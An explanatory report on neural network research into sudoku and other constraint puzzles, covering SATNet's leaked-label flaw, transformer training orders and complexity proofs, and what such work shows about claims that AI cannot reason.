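# What neural puzzle-solving research shows about claims that AI cannot do a reasoning task

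## Constraint puzzles and arguments that AI cannot solve them

AI researchers often test reasoning with puzzles that have a few exact rules. Common choices are sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one) and block-stacking problems, which require finding the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. These puzzles are useful tests because an experimenter can make them harder by a known amount and a short program can check any answer.

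When a neural network fails at a puzzle in such tests, some researchers take the failure as evidence of a limit on what networks of that type can do at all. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs match examples. Nobody writes the rules of the task into it. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In this report, a capability-ceiling argument is an argument that a kind of AI system cannot do a task, or will not within a stated period, because of its design or training. Anyone forecasting AI progress has to decide how much weight to give such arguments, and that depends on what they establish.

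### A small sudoku by hand

Sudoku is a constraint-satisfaction problem: a problem of giving values to variables so that every stated rule holds at once. Exam timetabling is another. There the variables are the exams, the values are time slots, and one of the rules is that no student sits two exams at the same hour. In sudoku the variables are the cells, the values are digits, and no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box. (The Tower of Hanoi and block stacking ask for a sequence of moves, which makes them planning problems, but people have built much the same arguments on them.)

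A 4×4 grid with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes is enough to show how solving works. This one comes from *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*, an undated essay on computer scientist Peter Norvig's website.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | | 4 |
| Row 2 | 4 | | 3 | |
| Row 3 | | 4 | | |
| Row 4 | | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Nine cells are empty and each could hold any of four digits, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to fill the grid. Row 4 already has a 2, a 4 and a 1, so by elimination its first cell must be 3. This rules out 196,608 of those fillings.

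The top-left cell must be 1 or 2, because its row has a 4 and its column has a 4 and a 3. Suppose we guess 1. Then no digit can go in row 2, column 2, because its row contains 4 and 3, its column contains 4 and 2, and its box now contains our 1. We erase the 1 and write 2 in the corner, and the remaining cells follow by elimination. The finished rows are 2314, 4132, 1423 and 3241.

Backtracking means trying a value, following its consequences, and undoing it if they break a rule. A more careful solver would not have needed to backtrack here, because row 2, column 2 could only hold a 1, and filling that cell first also settles the corner. On a hard 9×9 puzzle, though, simple elimination can stop yielding new digits while most of the grid is still empty.

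### Why ordinary programs find sudoku easy

*Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) describes a program that combines elimination with backtracking and whose core is about a page long. The program keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and applies two rules. If a cell has only one possible digit left, the program removes that digit from the lists for every other cell in the same row, column and box. If a row, column or box has only one place left for a digit, the program puts it there. Each removal can lead to more, and these two rules alone solved one easy puzzle.

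The two rules were not nearly enough to solve the first puzzle on Norvig's list of hard ones. They left 61 cells open, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. The program then guesses. It picks a cell with as few remaining digits as possible, because a guess between two digits is right half the time and a guess among seven rarely is, and it applies the two rules again after every guess. A wrong guess tends to produce a contradiction quickly, which rules out a huge number of combinations at once. In one cell of this puzzle, the only candidates were 6 and 9, and trying 9 led to a contradiction that eliminated half the combinations. The program had to check only 25 possibilities to solve the puzzle. Over 95 hard puzzles, it averaged 0.04 seconds per puzzle, and the slowest took 0.18 seconds.

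Later programs are far faster. The expanded essay reports that a five-page program solves 40,000 hard puzzles per second. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites Tdoku, a solver that takes about 2.7 millionths of a second per puzzle.

Occasionally a grid takes much longer. Of a million random grids Norvig generated, one took 189 seconds. It had several solutions, so it was not a proper sudoku, and much of its difficulty was bad luck. When Norvig shuffled the order in which the program tried digits, 27 of 30 runs finished in under 0.02 seconds and the other three took about 190 seconds. Even when backtracking is slow, it works through every possibility if it has to, so it will eventually find a solution if one exists, as Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) note in *G-RRM*.

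Everyone in this debate accepts that computers can solve sudoku. They disagree about whether a neural network can learn to do it from solved examples or from text, without a programmer supplying the elimination rules or the search. Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese company that released a collection of sudoku puzzles as a test for language models, granted that computers had long solved sudoku by search. It wanted to know whether a model could find the insight that a puzzle's designer had built into the puzzle. Whether networks can learn without being given the rules has some interest beyond puzzles, because most tasks that people want AI to do have no exact rules that a programmer could write down.

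### What NP-completeness covers

Papers on this subject often mention that sudoku is NP-complete, which can sound like an explanation of why networks struggle with it. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems, such as "can this grid be completed?", where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" here means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. No one has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

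Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved the result for sudoku under its older name, Number Place. The University of Oxford course notes *NP-completeness of SUDOKU* give a simplified version of the proof. It begins with a partly filled Latin square, an n×n grid in which each of n numbers must appear once in every row and column. Completing such a square is already known to be NP-complete. The proof turns that square into an n²×n² sudoku, so a 4×4 Latin square becomes a 16×16 sudoku.

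The proof therefore concerns what happens as the grid grows without limit. The newspaper puzzle is always 9×9, and the number of 9×9 puzzles is finite, so some fixed number of steps is enough to solve them all. A proof about growth doesn't show whether that number is large or small in practice.

Kong and colleagues leave out this proviso. They call sudoku NP-complete and say that, for puzzles of its type, a network's design alone cannot turn approximately learned rules into exact ones unless someone resolves P versus NP. That does not follow for 9×9 grids, because some fixed network, though perhaps an enormous one, could in principle map every such puzzle to its solution. NP-completeness also applies equally to Norvig's program, which solves these puzzles with a page of Python, so it cannot by itself explain why a network fails. Their distinction between solving and checking still holds for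 9×9 grids. Checking a finished grid means looking over 27 rows, columns and boxes, however much backtracking it took to fill them.

### The networks in question

The transformer is the network design behind most language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text, and the last layer predicts the next token. The number of layers is the same for every token, so a transformer has the same depth of computation available for an obvious digit as for one that depends on a dozen guesses. Several formal results about what transformers cannot compute in one pass start from this mismatch.

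A language model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a model that writes a thousand tokens runs through its layers a thousand times. On the small grid above, the model might try a 1 in the corner, find that another cell then has no possible digit, and go back and try 2 instead. It can't erase the bad guess, so it has to keep treating that guess as withdrawn. A long search also uses more of the token budget, which is the most text a model may write in one attempt, including the chain of thought.

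A recursive network adds computation by applying the same layers repeatedly to its internal state before answering, without writing out intermediate steps. In the versions that Bertram and colleagues study, a single block of transformer-style layers refines an internal representation of the puzzle over many passes, and each pass yields a proposal for the whole grid. A digit proposed in an early pass can therefore change in a later one. The final grid may still break a rule, because the network applies an update it learned from examples and does not carry out logical deductions.

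A specialist network learns to solve a single kind of puzzle and can do nothing else. Its designers encode each grid as a row of symbols and train the network on puzzles paired with their solutions. A general-purpose language model has to work from a description of the rules in words, and sudoku made up a tiny part of its training data. Because the distinction is about training, a specialist may be an ordinary transformer or a recursive network. The distinction matters for ceiling arguments because one successful specialist refutes "neural networks cannot solve hard sudoku" but not "language models cannot solve hard sudoku".

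### A proof, a measurement and a prediction

People use "AI cannot do this" for three rather different claims. One is a proof about an architecture, meaning a mathematical result on what any network of a given design can compute. Another is a measured failure of present models. The last is a prediction that more scale or more training will not help. Here is an invented example of each:

- Proof: "If P differs from NP, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can complete sudoku grids of every size without writing intermediate steps."
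- Measurement: "In March, Model A solved none of 100 hard 9×9 puzzles, with one attempt at each and no tools."
- Prediction: "Making language models larger and training them longer will not produce one that reliably solves hard 9×9 puzzles."

Suppose the proof is correct, and a year later a larger model solves nearly every hard 9×9 puzzle after writing 50,000 tokens of working for each. The prediction was wrong, but the proof still holds because it concerned grids of every size and models that write no working, while the new model was tested on one size and wrote a lot of working. Model A's March score also remains an accurate record of how it performed then. Conversely, the prediction might come true for a reason unrelated to the proof, such as no company caring enough about sudoku to train a model for it.

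Forecasters mostly want predictions, but the evidence is mostly proofs and measurements, so the weak point is usually the inference from that evidence to a prediction. Some writers keep these claims separate. In March 2025, Sakana AI wrote that its hardest puzzles were "utterly out of reach of today's strongest reasoning models", where the word "today's" limits the claim to models available at the time.

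Kong and colleagues are harder to classify because they make two kinds of claim. They say that purely neural methods cannot close the gap to certified correctness "regardless of scale", which on one reading is close to true by definition. Even if a network had solved every puzzle it was ever given, it would supply no certificate that its next answer was right, and the user would need a separate check. That is compatible with a perfect score, so it should not change a forecast about scores. They also claim that such networks will keep breaking rules on puzzles unlike those in their training, even with extra computation at test time. This could turn out false, and to their credit they specify what would refute it. A purely neural system would have to break the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a preregistered test of unfamiliar puzzles, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of that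 result.

### The conditions behind "cannot"

Every such claim also depends on the conditions of a test, whether or not the person making it spells them out. Many of them belong to the harness, the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, memory, feedback and number of attempts. At a minimum a reader needs to know:

- Which model. This means the name, the version and the date, and whether it was a specialist or a general-purpose language model. "Language models cannot" is a large generalization from two models in one month.
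- The token budget. If the backtracking a puzzle requires would not fit in the space allowed, the failure may say little about the model's reasoning.
- Which tools. A language model that can run code could write something like Norvig's program, and the test would then measure programming. Kong and colleagues call a system purely neural only if it uses no outside solver or rule checker while answering and its design does not enforce the rules.
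- How many attempts, and who chooses among them. One network in their survey produces 4,096 candidate answers per puzzle and picks by a form of voting. With an outside checker to do the picking, one correct candidate among the thousands would be enough.
- Which puzzles, and from what starting point. Some 9×9 grids need no guessing at all. In some of its tests Sakana AI gave models grids that were already partly completed.
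- What counts as solved.

The scoring rule can change a result substantially. If a hypothetical network fills each blank cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, its cell accuracy is 99%. On puzzles with 50 blanks, however, its exact-solve rate, the share of puzzles in which every cell is right, is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Bertram and colleagues report the exact-solve rate, which seems the right choice for a constraint-satisfaction problem, since a grid with one wrong digit breaks the rules.

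## Networks trained on sudoku before 2025

In 2016 Kyubyong Park trained a convolutional network, a type normally used to recognize pictures, on sudoku grids treated as 9×9 images. The network repeatedly filled in the digit it rated most probable. It solved 70% of its test puzzles, which had 24 to 36 givens (digits printed in the grid at the start). In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) compared that score with their own network's 96.6% on puzzles with only 17 givens, the fewest a sudoku with a single solution can have.

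### Messages between cells

Palm and colleagues' network represents the puzzle as 81 cells, each with links to the 20 others that share its row, column or box. Every cell has a state, which is a list of numbers. At the start the state encodes the cell's position and its given digit, if it has one. The network then repeats the same step many times:

1. Each cell sends a message to every cell it has a link to. The message from cell i to cell j is mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two cells' current states and f is a small neural network.
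2. Each cell adds up the messages it receives.
3. A second small network, g, computes the cell's new state from its old state, its starting information xⱼ and the sum of its messages: new hⱼ = g(hⱼ, xⱼ, Σmᵢⱼ).
4. A third network turns the state into nine probabilities, one for each digit.

The system applies the same small networks to every cell at every step, so it has only about 200,000 adjustable numbers. The links specify which cells constrain each other but not how, so the network had to learn from solved puzzles that two linked cells cannot hold the same digit.

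The 4×4 grid from the previous section shows why one step of message passing is not enough. Its top-left cell could at first hold 1, 2 or 3. The first step settles the bottom-left cell as 3 and the cell in row 2, column 2 as 1. Those two cells can pass on their digits only in the next step, which leaves 2 for the corner. Palm and colleagues trained their network to run for 32 steps, and a version limited to a single step solved no puzzles.

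During training, they also measured the error after every step, which favors a procedure that reaches the right grid and stays there. A version that measured the error only at the last step was harder to train and less accurate. The full version improved when it ran for more steps than it had in training. It fully solved 94.1% of puzzles with 17 givens after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64.

So both the architecture and the supervision had changed since Park's attempt. Some of the improvement came from structure that the designers supplied. A hand-designed message-passing method, adapted to sudoku and requiring no learning, had already reached 92.5% on 17-given puzzles. The result also depended on Norvig's program, which Palm and colleagues used to produce the solutions that their network trained on. They wanted a component that could sit inside a larger network and learn along with it, which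 Norvig's program cannot do.

Palm and colleagues call the 17-given puzzles the "hardest", but some puzzles with few givens can be solved by simple elimination, and some with more cannot. Gao and Huang (2026) observe in *What must be built in?* that this whole line of work graded puzzles by their number of givens, not by the length of the deduction they require.

### SATNet and pictures of digits

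Palm and colleagues had told their network which cells constrain each other. In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) wanted a network to learn that as well. They started from satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions called clauses. In the MAXSAT version, the aim is to meet as many clauses as possible.

Sudoku can be written as 729 true-or-false statements, one for each cell and digit, such as "row 1, column 1 holds 5". The rules become clauses such as "row 1, column 1 does not hold 5, or row 1, column 2 does not hold 5". Normally a programmer writes the clauses and a solver works out which statements are true. SATNet is a network layer that learns a numerical table, S, in place of the clauses.

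The difficulty is that neural networks learn through small adjustments, and there is nothing between true and false to adjust. SATNet therefore replaces each statement with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. One extra arrow, t, marks the direction of truth. The probability that a statement with arrow v is true depends on the angle between the two:

P(true) = arccos(−v·t) / π

An arrow pointing along t gives a probability of 1, one at right angles to t gives ½, and one pointing the opposite way gives 0. The layer holds the arrows for the given digits fixed and turns the others, one at a time, to minimize ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩, where the columns of V are the arrows. This quantity is a smooth approximation of the number of clauses that fail. Wang and colleagues worked out how the final arrows change when S changes, so ordinary training can adjust S.

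After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A convolutional network modeled on Park's solved 72.6% of the training puzzles but only 0.04% of the new ones, so it had mostly memorized its training data. Wang and colleagues then scrambled the input so that neighboring cells were no longer next to each other. SATNet still scored 98.3%, which is good evidence that it did not depend on the visual layout.

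SATNet's results on visual sudoku drew the most attention. In this version, each given digit is a picture of a handwritten numeral, and a picture of a zero marks a blank. A convolutional network reads the 81 pictures and passes its guesses to the SATNet layer, and the two parts train together. The system solved 63.2% of new boards. Wang and colleagues put the theoretical best for their design at 74.7%, because the convolutional network was right 99.2% of the time and the average board had 36.2 filled cells (0.992³⁶·² ≈ 0.747). They concluded that SATNet could learn the rules from pictures "in a way that was not possible with previous architectures". The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning.

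### The leaked labels

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first presented in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues found a flaw in SATNet's published code. The training error covered the whole solution, including the cells that were already filled, when it was supposed to cover only the blank cells.

Including the given cells in the training error made no difference for ordinary sudoku, because SATNet copies the given digits straight to its output and those cells never contribute any error. It mattered a great deal when the given digits were handwritten pictures. If the top-left cell showed an 8 and the picture reader took it for a 3, the training error included a correction toward 8. The picture reader was therefore receiving a label for every picture. This split the task into two much easier ones: recognizing labeled digits, which networks had done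 well for decades, and then solving sudoku from symbols.

Chang and colleagues removed the filled cells from the error and retrained the system. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributed. The score on visual sudoku fell to 0% on both the training puzzles and the new ones, and the picture reader never did better than chance. The score on ordinary sudoku was 97.6% with or without the change.

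Without the labels, the network has to learn what each picture means from its effect on the blank cells. This is a small case of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. It is hard because the rules would help the network identify the digits, but it has to learn the rules from boards whose digits it cannot yet identify.

The apparent progress in the 2019 paper came from supervision that nobody had intended to provide. The network seemed to have learned perception and logic together from the answers alone, which networks still could not do. Discovering this required access to the code, because the problem was not visible in the test score alone.

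### Repairs, and a second look at the scores

The first repair kept SATNet and changed how training began. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) used another network to group the pictures by appearance, without labels and with about 95% accuracy. This grouped pictures of the same digit without identifying the digit. A second stage used the answers for the blank cells to match groups to digits. After normal training, the system solved 64.8% of new boards without the leak, close to the 66.5% that Topan and colleagues measured for the original system with it.

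The repair failed when the grouping was less than about 88% accurate, which happened in four of ten grouping runs. Chang and colleagues had found that even with the leak, eight of ten training runs failed completely. Topan and colleagues traced part of this failure to a minor bug in SATNet's code rather than to the method itself, and a small correction made training stable.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, changed the architecture. They took a single transformer block, ran it 32 times in training and 64 times in testing, and measured the error after every pass. This makes it a recursive network. Unlike Palm and colleagues, they did not specify which cells share a row, column or box. Their tests on common sets of puzzles gave these exact-solve rates, with no leaked labels in the picture versions:

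| Network | Symbols, 31–42 givens | Symbols, 17–34 givens | Symbols, 17 givens | Pictures, 31–42 givens | Pictures, 17–34 givens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational network of Palm and colleagues | 100% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 0% | 0% |
| SATNet of Wang and colleagues | 98.3% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SATNet with the repair by Topan and colleagues | – | – | – | 64.8% | 0% |
| Recurrent transformer of Yang and colleagues | 100% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 75.6% |

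The SATNet row shows a weakness that received less attention than the leak. Even on ordinary sudoku, where nobody disputes the original score, SATNet had succeeded only on puzzles with many givens. It solved 6.1% of the harder set, even though it had twenty times as many puzzles to train on.

The 93.5% is also well above the "theoretical best" of 74.7%, even though Yang and colleagues used the same design of picture reader. The 74.7% was calculated correctly, but from the false assumption that one misread digit always ruins a board. Topan and colleagues had already pointed out that a misread digit need not ruin the board, because if two pictures in the same row both look like 7s, one of them is probably something else.

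A version of the new network with 64 different blocks in sequence, and no repetition, did much worse than the recurrent versions. Yang and colleagues' result showed that transformers can be suited to such problems. They remark that, given GPT-3's failures on sudoku and the better record of other designs, "one might conclude that Transformers are unsuitable" for them, which would have been a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2022. Chang and colleagues were right about SATNet in 2020, but results by 2021 showed that their finding was not a limit on neural networks in general.

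Other researchers have gone back to supplying the rules. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a layer that takes the constraints from the programmer and guarantees that its output obeys them. In their sudoku test it got 66% of boards right, against 25% for the strongest rival that could handle problems of that size. (A grid can obey every rule and still be the answer to a different puzzle.)

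### The order of the steps

All of these networks produce a whole grid at each pass, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network trained that way could learn sudoku. They trained an ordinary transformer with 8 layers and 42 million parameters from scratch on 1.8 million puzzles. They presented each puzzle as a list of filled cells and trained the network only to predict the next token, which could be a row, a column or a digit.

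A solved puzzle can appear as a list in many orders, and the order turned out to decide the result.

| Order of cells in the training lists | Blank cells right | Exact-solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Order in which a solver filled them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The solver was a hand-written program that used seven techniques from human players. It filled easy cells first, so each new digit followed from earlier ones by a fairly short deduction. In the top-left-to-bottom-right order, the first blank cell might be one that a person would fill last. The model would then have to do most of the puzzle's reasoning within its 8 layers before it could output its first digit.

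Most of the errors that remained came from picking the wrong cell to fill next. When the solver selected the cell and the model supplied only the digit, the share of correct cells rose to 99%. The same help did little for the model trained on random orders, which reached only 55%. Shah and colleagues then let the better model track five partial answers at once and return the most probable one. This raised its exact-solve rate to 94.2%.

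The network, puzzles and training objective were the same in every row of the table, and only the order of the training lists changed. If Shah and colleagues had stopped after the first two rows, they could have published a convincing paper arguing that next-token prediction cannot handle sudoku. Others had suggested that next-token prediction might be a flawed objective for tasks that involve planning. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of the 3,000 puzzles that Shah and colleagues gave them, which seemed to support this view.

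Shah and colleagues kept only puzzles that their solver could finish without guessing, so their model succeeded without having to learn backtracking. They acknowledge this and describe their puzzles as ones where filling any cell is progress. The order in which the solver fills cells also reflects a good deal of human knowledge about which cells are easy, although the model had no access to the solver when tested without hints.

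Shah and colleagues are also too generous in comparing the transformer with the relational network. The transformer solved 95.4% of Palm and colleagues' full test set of 18,000 puzzles, which they call comparable to the relational network's 96.6%, but that score covers only the puzzles with 17 givens. On the full set, the relational network solved 98.9%, according to Yang and colleagues, so the transformer failed about four times as often.

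The solver, like Norvig's program, keeps a list of the digits still possible in each blank cell. Shah and colleagues also tested whether the trained model had anything similar. They stopped it partway through a puzzle, named a blank cell and looked at which digits it rated most probable there. If the solver's list had three digits, they took the model's top three. The two lists overlapped by 93% when 35 cells were filled and by 99% when 75 were. Training had not rewarded the model for ranking the wrong digits in any particular way.

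This makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorized common sequences of digits. The measure is lenient, though, because it covers only puzzles the model went on to solve, takes the length of each list from the solver, and gives credit for partial matches.

### Repetition or step-by-step targets

Palm, Yang and Shah, each with colleagues, trained networks to work through the puzzle in stages and gave them a training signal at each stage. It is hard to tell from their results whether the stages or the signals mattered more. Gao and Huang separated the two on 4×4 puzzles, using spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses somewhat as neurons do.

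The network in Gao and Huang's best system learned a single operation, finding every cell that has only one possible digit left. An outside program wrote those digits into the grid and ran the network again. This system solved 98.7% of puzzles whose solution grids had never appeared in training. The score was 69% when they kept the outside loop but trained the network on finished solutions, and also when they kept the step-by-step targets but left the network to do the repetition internally.

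Neither ingredient was enough alone for spiking networks. The ranking was the same for ordinary networks, but internal repetition with step-by-step targets came within 6 points of the best system. This suggests that the targets account for more of the performance in ordinary networks, which most of this debate is about. But a 4×4 puzzle never requires a guess, so the experiment cannot show what a network needs to learn backtracking.

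### How people learn the same technique

Claims that networks cannot reason often rest on an unstated comparison with people, who are assumed to find such puzzles easy once someone explains the rules. Nam and McClelland (2021) tested this assumption in *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback*, using one sudoku technique, the hidden single. This technique, Norvig's second rule, puts a digit in the only place left for it in a row or column.

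The researchers recruited adults in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the 1,985 people who entered, they turned away 1,714 who had some experience of sudoku or showed they could already do it. The other 271 took a tutorial based on a single puzzle, followed by 25 practice puzzles with an explanation after every mistake, and 64 test puzzles. In each puzzle, participants had to fill in the digit for one marked cell, and they earned a bonus for every puzzle they solved on the first attempt.

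Only 88 people, about a third, reached the researchers' standard of a predicted accuracy above 80% by the end of practice. About 20 more caught on later. Most of the rest learned to narrow the choice to two digits and then in effect guessed, so they were right about half the time. None of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school met the standard. Nam and McClelland suggest that schooling may teach people how to learn from explanations, though it is also possible that people who are good at such tasks take more mathematics.

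The researchers excluded anyone with experience, which probably removed many of the people who would have found sudoku easiest, and paid online workers may not have tried very hard. These figures therefore do not show that two-thirds of adults are unable to learn sudoku. Still, the task was a single deduction rather than a whole puzzle, and came with a tutorial and feedback. Researchers need to test people on the same task before they treat a network's failure at sudoku as the absence of something all people have.

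The study gives much stronger support to a narrower claim, that some people can learn a correct method from a few practice puzzles. Of the 88 successful learners, more than half were probably using a correct method by their third practice puzzle, and 94% were by their tenth. The networks in this section needed between 9,000 and 1.8 million examples, although they were learning to solve entire grids.

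Nam and McClelland drew the important digits in the practice puzzles from a set of four. The successful learners were just as accurate and fast when the test put other digits in those roles. Nam and McClelland then trained a version of Palm and colleagues' relational network on the task. It transferred perfectly to new rows, columns and positions, which its built-in links treat alike, but it failed badly on digits that had not filled those roles in training. A GPT-3 model from the same period could explain the technique correctly when asked but solved only 70% of the puzzles.

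## Proofs and experiments on multi-step reasoning in transformers

Networks such as SATNet each learned one kind of puzzle. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general-purpose language models could carry out long chains of dependent steps, and concluded that they mostly could not. Around the same time, theorists proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Writers often cite the experiments and the proofs together, but the two support each other less than one might expect.

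### Three tasks with many steps

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the main language models of the company OpenAI, on three tasks:

- Multiplying whole numbers of up to five digits.
- Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about a row of houses. A famous version from 1962, which Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes, gives 15 sentences about five houses, such as "The Englishman lives in the red house", and asks who owns the zebra. Like sudoku, it is a constraint-satisfaction problem.
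- Choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum, without choosing two that are next to each other. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

The list task suits dynamic programming, which solves smaller problems and reuses their answers. If b(i) is the best sum available from the first i numbers and aᵢ is the i-th number, then b(i) = max(b(i−1), b(i−2) + aᵢ), because the solver either skips the i-th number or takes it and skips the one before. For the list 3, 5, 4, the successive values of b(i) are 3, 5 and 7.

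For each problem, Dziri and colleagues drew a computation graph, a diagram of the steps in a standard method. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The addition depends on the carry from the first multiplication, and the longest chain of such dependencies is the depth of the graph. The graphs let the researchers measure difficulty and, when a model wrote out its working, find the step where it went wrong.

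GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew, according to figures from Dziri and colleagues and Quanta Magazine:

| Problem | GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Three-digit × three-digit multiplication | 59% |
| Four-digit × four-digit multiplication | 4% |
| Riddle with 2 houses and 2 attributes each | 100% |
| Riddle with 4 houses and 4 attributes each | 10% |
| Riddle with 5 houses and 5 attributes each | 0% |

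### What fine-tuning taught GPT-3

To test whether the models had seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further on one task, using about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 riddles. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Its training included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit products, but it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit products right.

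This pattern did not change when the training examples included the intermediate steps. It also did not change with much longer training, which sometimes makes a network switch from memorizing to following a general rule. The researchers spent $90,000 trying longer training on multiplication alone.

Dziri and colleagues then checked how often pieces of each test problem's computation graph had appeared in the training data. The pieces were much more common for problems that the model got right. They concluded that the models match fragments of solutions they have seen and do not learn the underlying procedure. This fits the failure on larger problems, but the evidence is a correlation, and almost any learner does better on familiar material. The researchers had no access to the models' internal states, so they could not look for a procedure directly.

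Their results are a fair record of what GPT-3 learned from that training. But they also argued that producing text one token at a time creates a fundamental difficulty that telling the model to write out its steps would not remove, and that argument is also a prediction about later models.

Other training choices have given better results on larger problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When they attached extra information about each digit's position, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without it. As with the order of cells in Shah and colleagues' sudoku lists, accuracy depended mostly on how the data represented the problem.

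### Multiplication since 2023

Later models have largely overcome the weakness in multiplication, provided that they can write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) includes these scores, which count an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits are:

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
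| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

The problems differ from those of 2023, so the percentages are not directly comparable with GPT-4's. The comparison within each row is more informative. GPT-5 failed most of the problems without room to reason and solved nearly all of them with it, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that step-by-step working would not help.

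Answering without any working remains difficult, at least for small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, with at most ten tokens for each answer. The best model got 60.8% right overall, on mostly two-digit problems. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% right on three-digit by three-digit products, less than half of GPT-4's score in 2023. Bolton and colleagues note that the models in commercial products have improved at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations.

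Newer logic-puzzle tests, such as Sakana AI's sudoku collection, use different and often harder puzzles than Einstein's riddle, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

One theoretical explanation of why written steps matter compares a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input.

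TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of layers stays the same however long the input becomes, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a circuit is like a huge staff of clerks who finish every job in the same number of rounds, with more clerks allowed for longer jobs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in one pass and its numerical precision, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Under this bound, doubling the input adds only a constant number of bits. The proof uses the fact that each transformer layer works on every position at once, mostly by taking weighted averages, which a few layers of gates can also do. A transformer with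 a fixed number of layers can therefore be converted into a circuit with a fixed, somewhat larger number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical use.

Placing transformers in TC⁰ does not by itself rule out any particular task. Showing that they cannot solve systems of linear equations in one pass requires also assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Ruling out sudoku on grids of every size requires assuming that TC⁰ differs from NP. Most complexity theorists believe both, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still list whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Of the hard problems Merrill and Sabharwal name, only planning in full generality needs no such assumption,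 because it belongs to a class that is provably larger than TC⁰.

But multiplication is inside TC⁰. A circuit can form all the partial products at once and add them in a fixed number of rounds. The theorem therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can express all three of their tasks, so the failures they found were failures to learn the tasks and did not result from the TC⁰ limit.

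### Looking up one fact through another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on a task that sounds much easier, function composition, in which the answer to one lookup is the input to the next. For example, a prompt might list the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n possible mothers, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

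A single transformer layer has trouble because it must gather information from the list of professions before it has determined that John's mother is Helen. To answer correctly for any name, it would have to carry the whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. The layer can carry only H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (parts of the layer that each gather information separately), d is how many numbers each head produces, and p is the number of bits in each number. If this is fewer bits than the list takes, the layer must sometimes answer wrongly.

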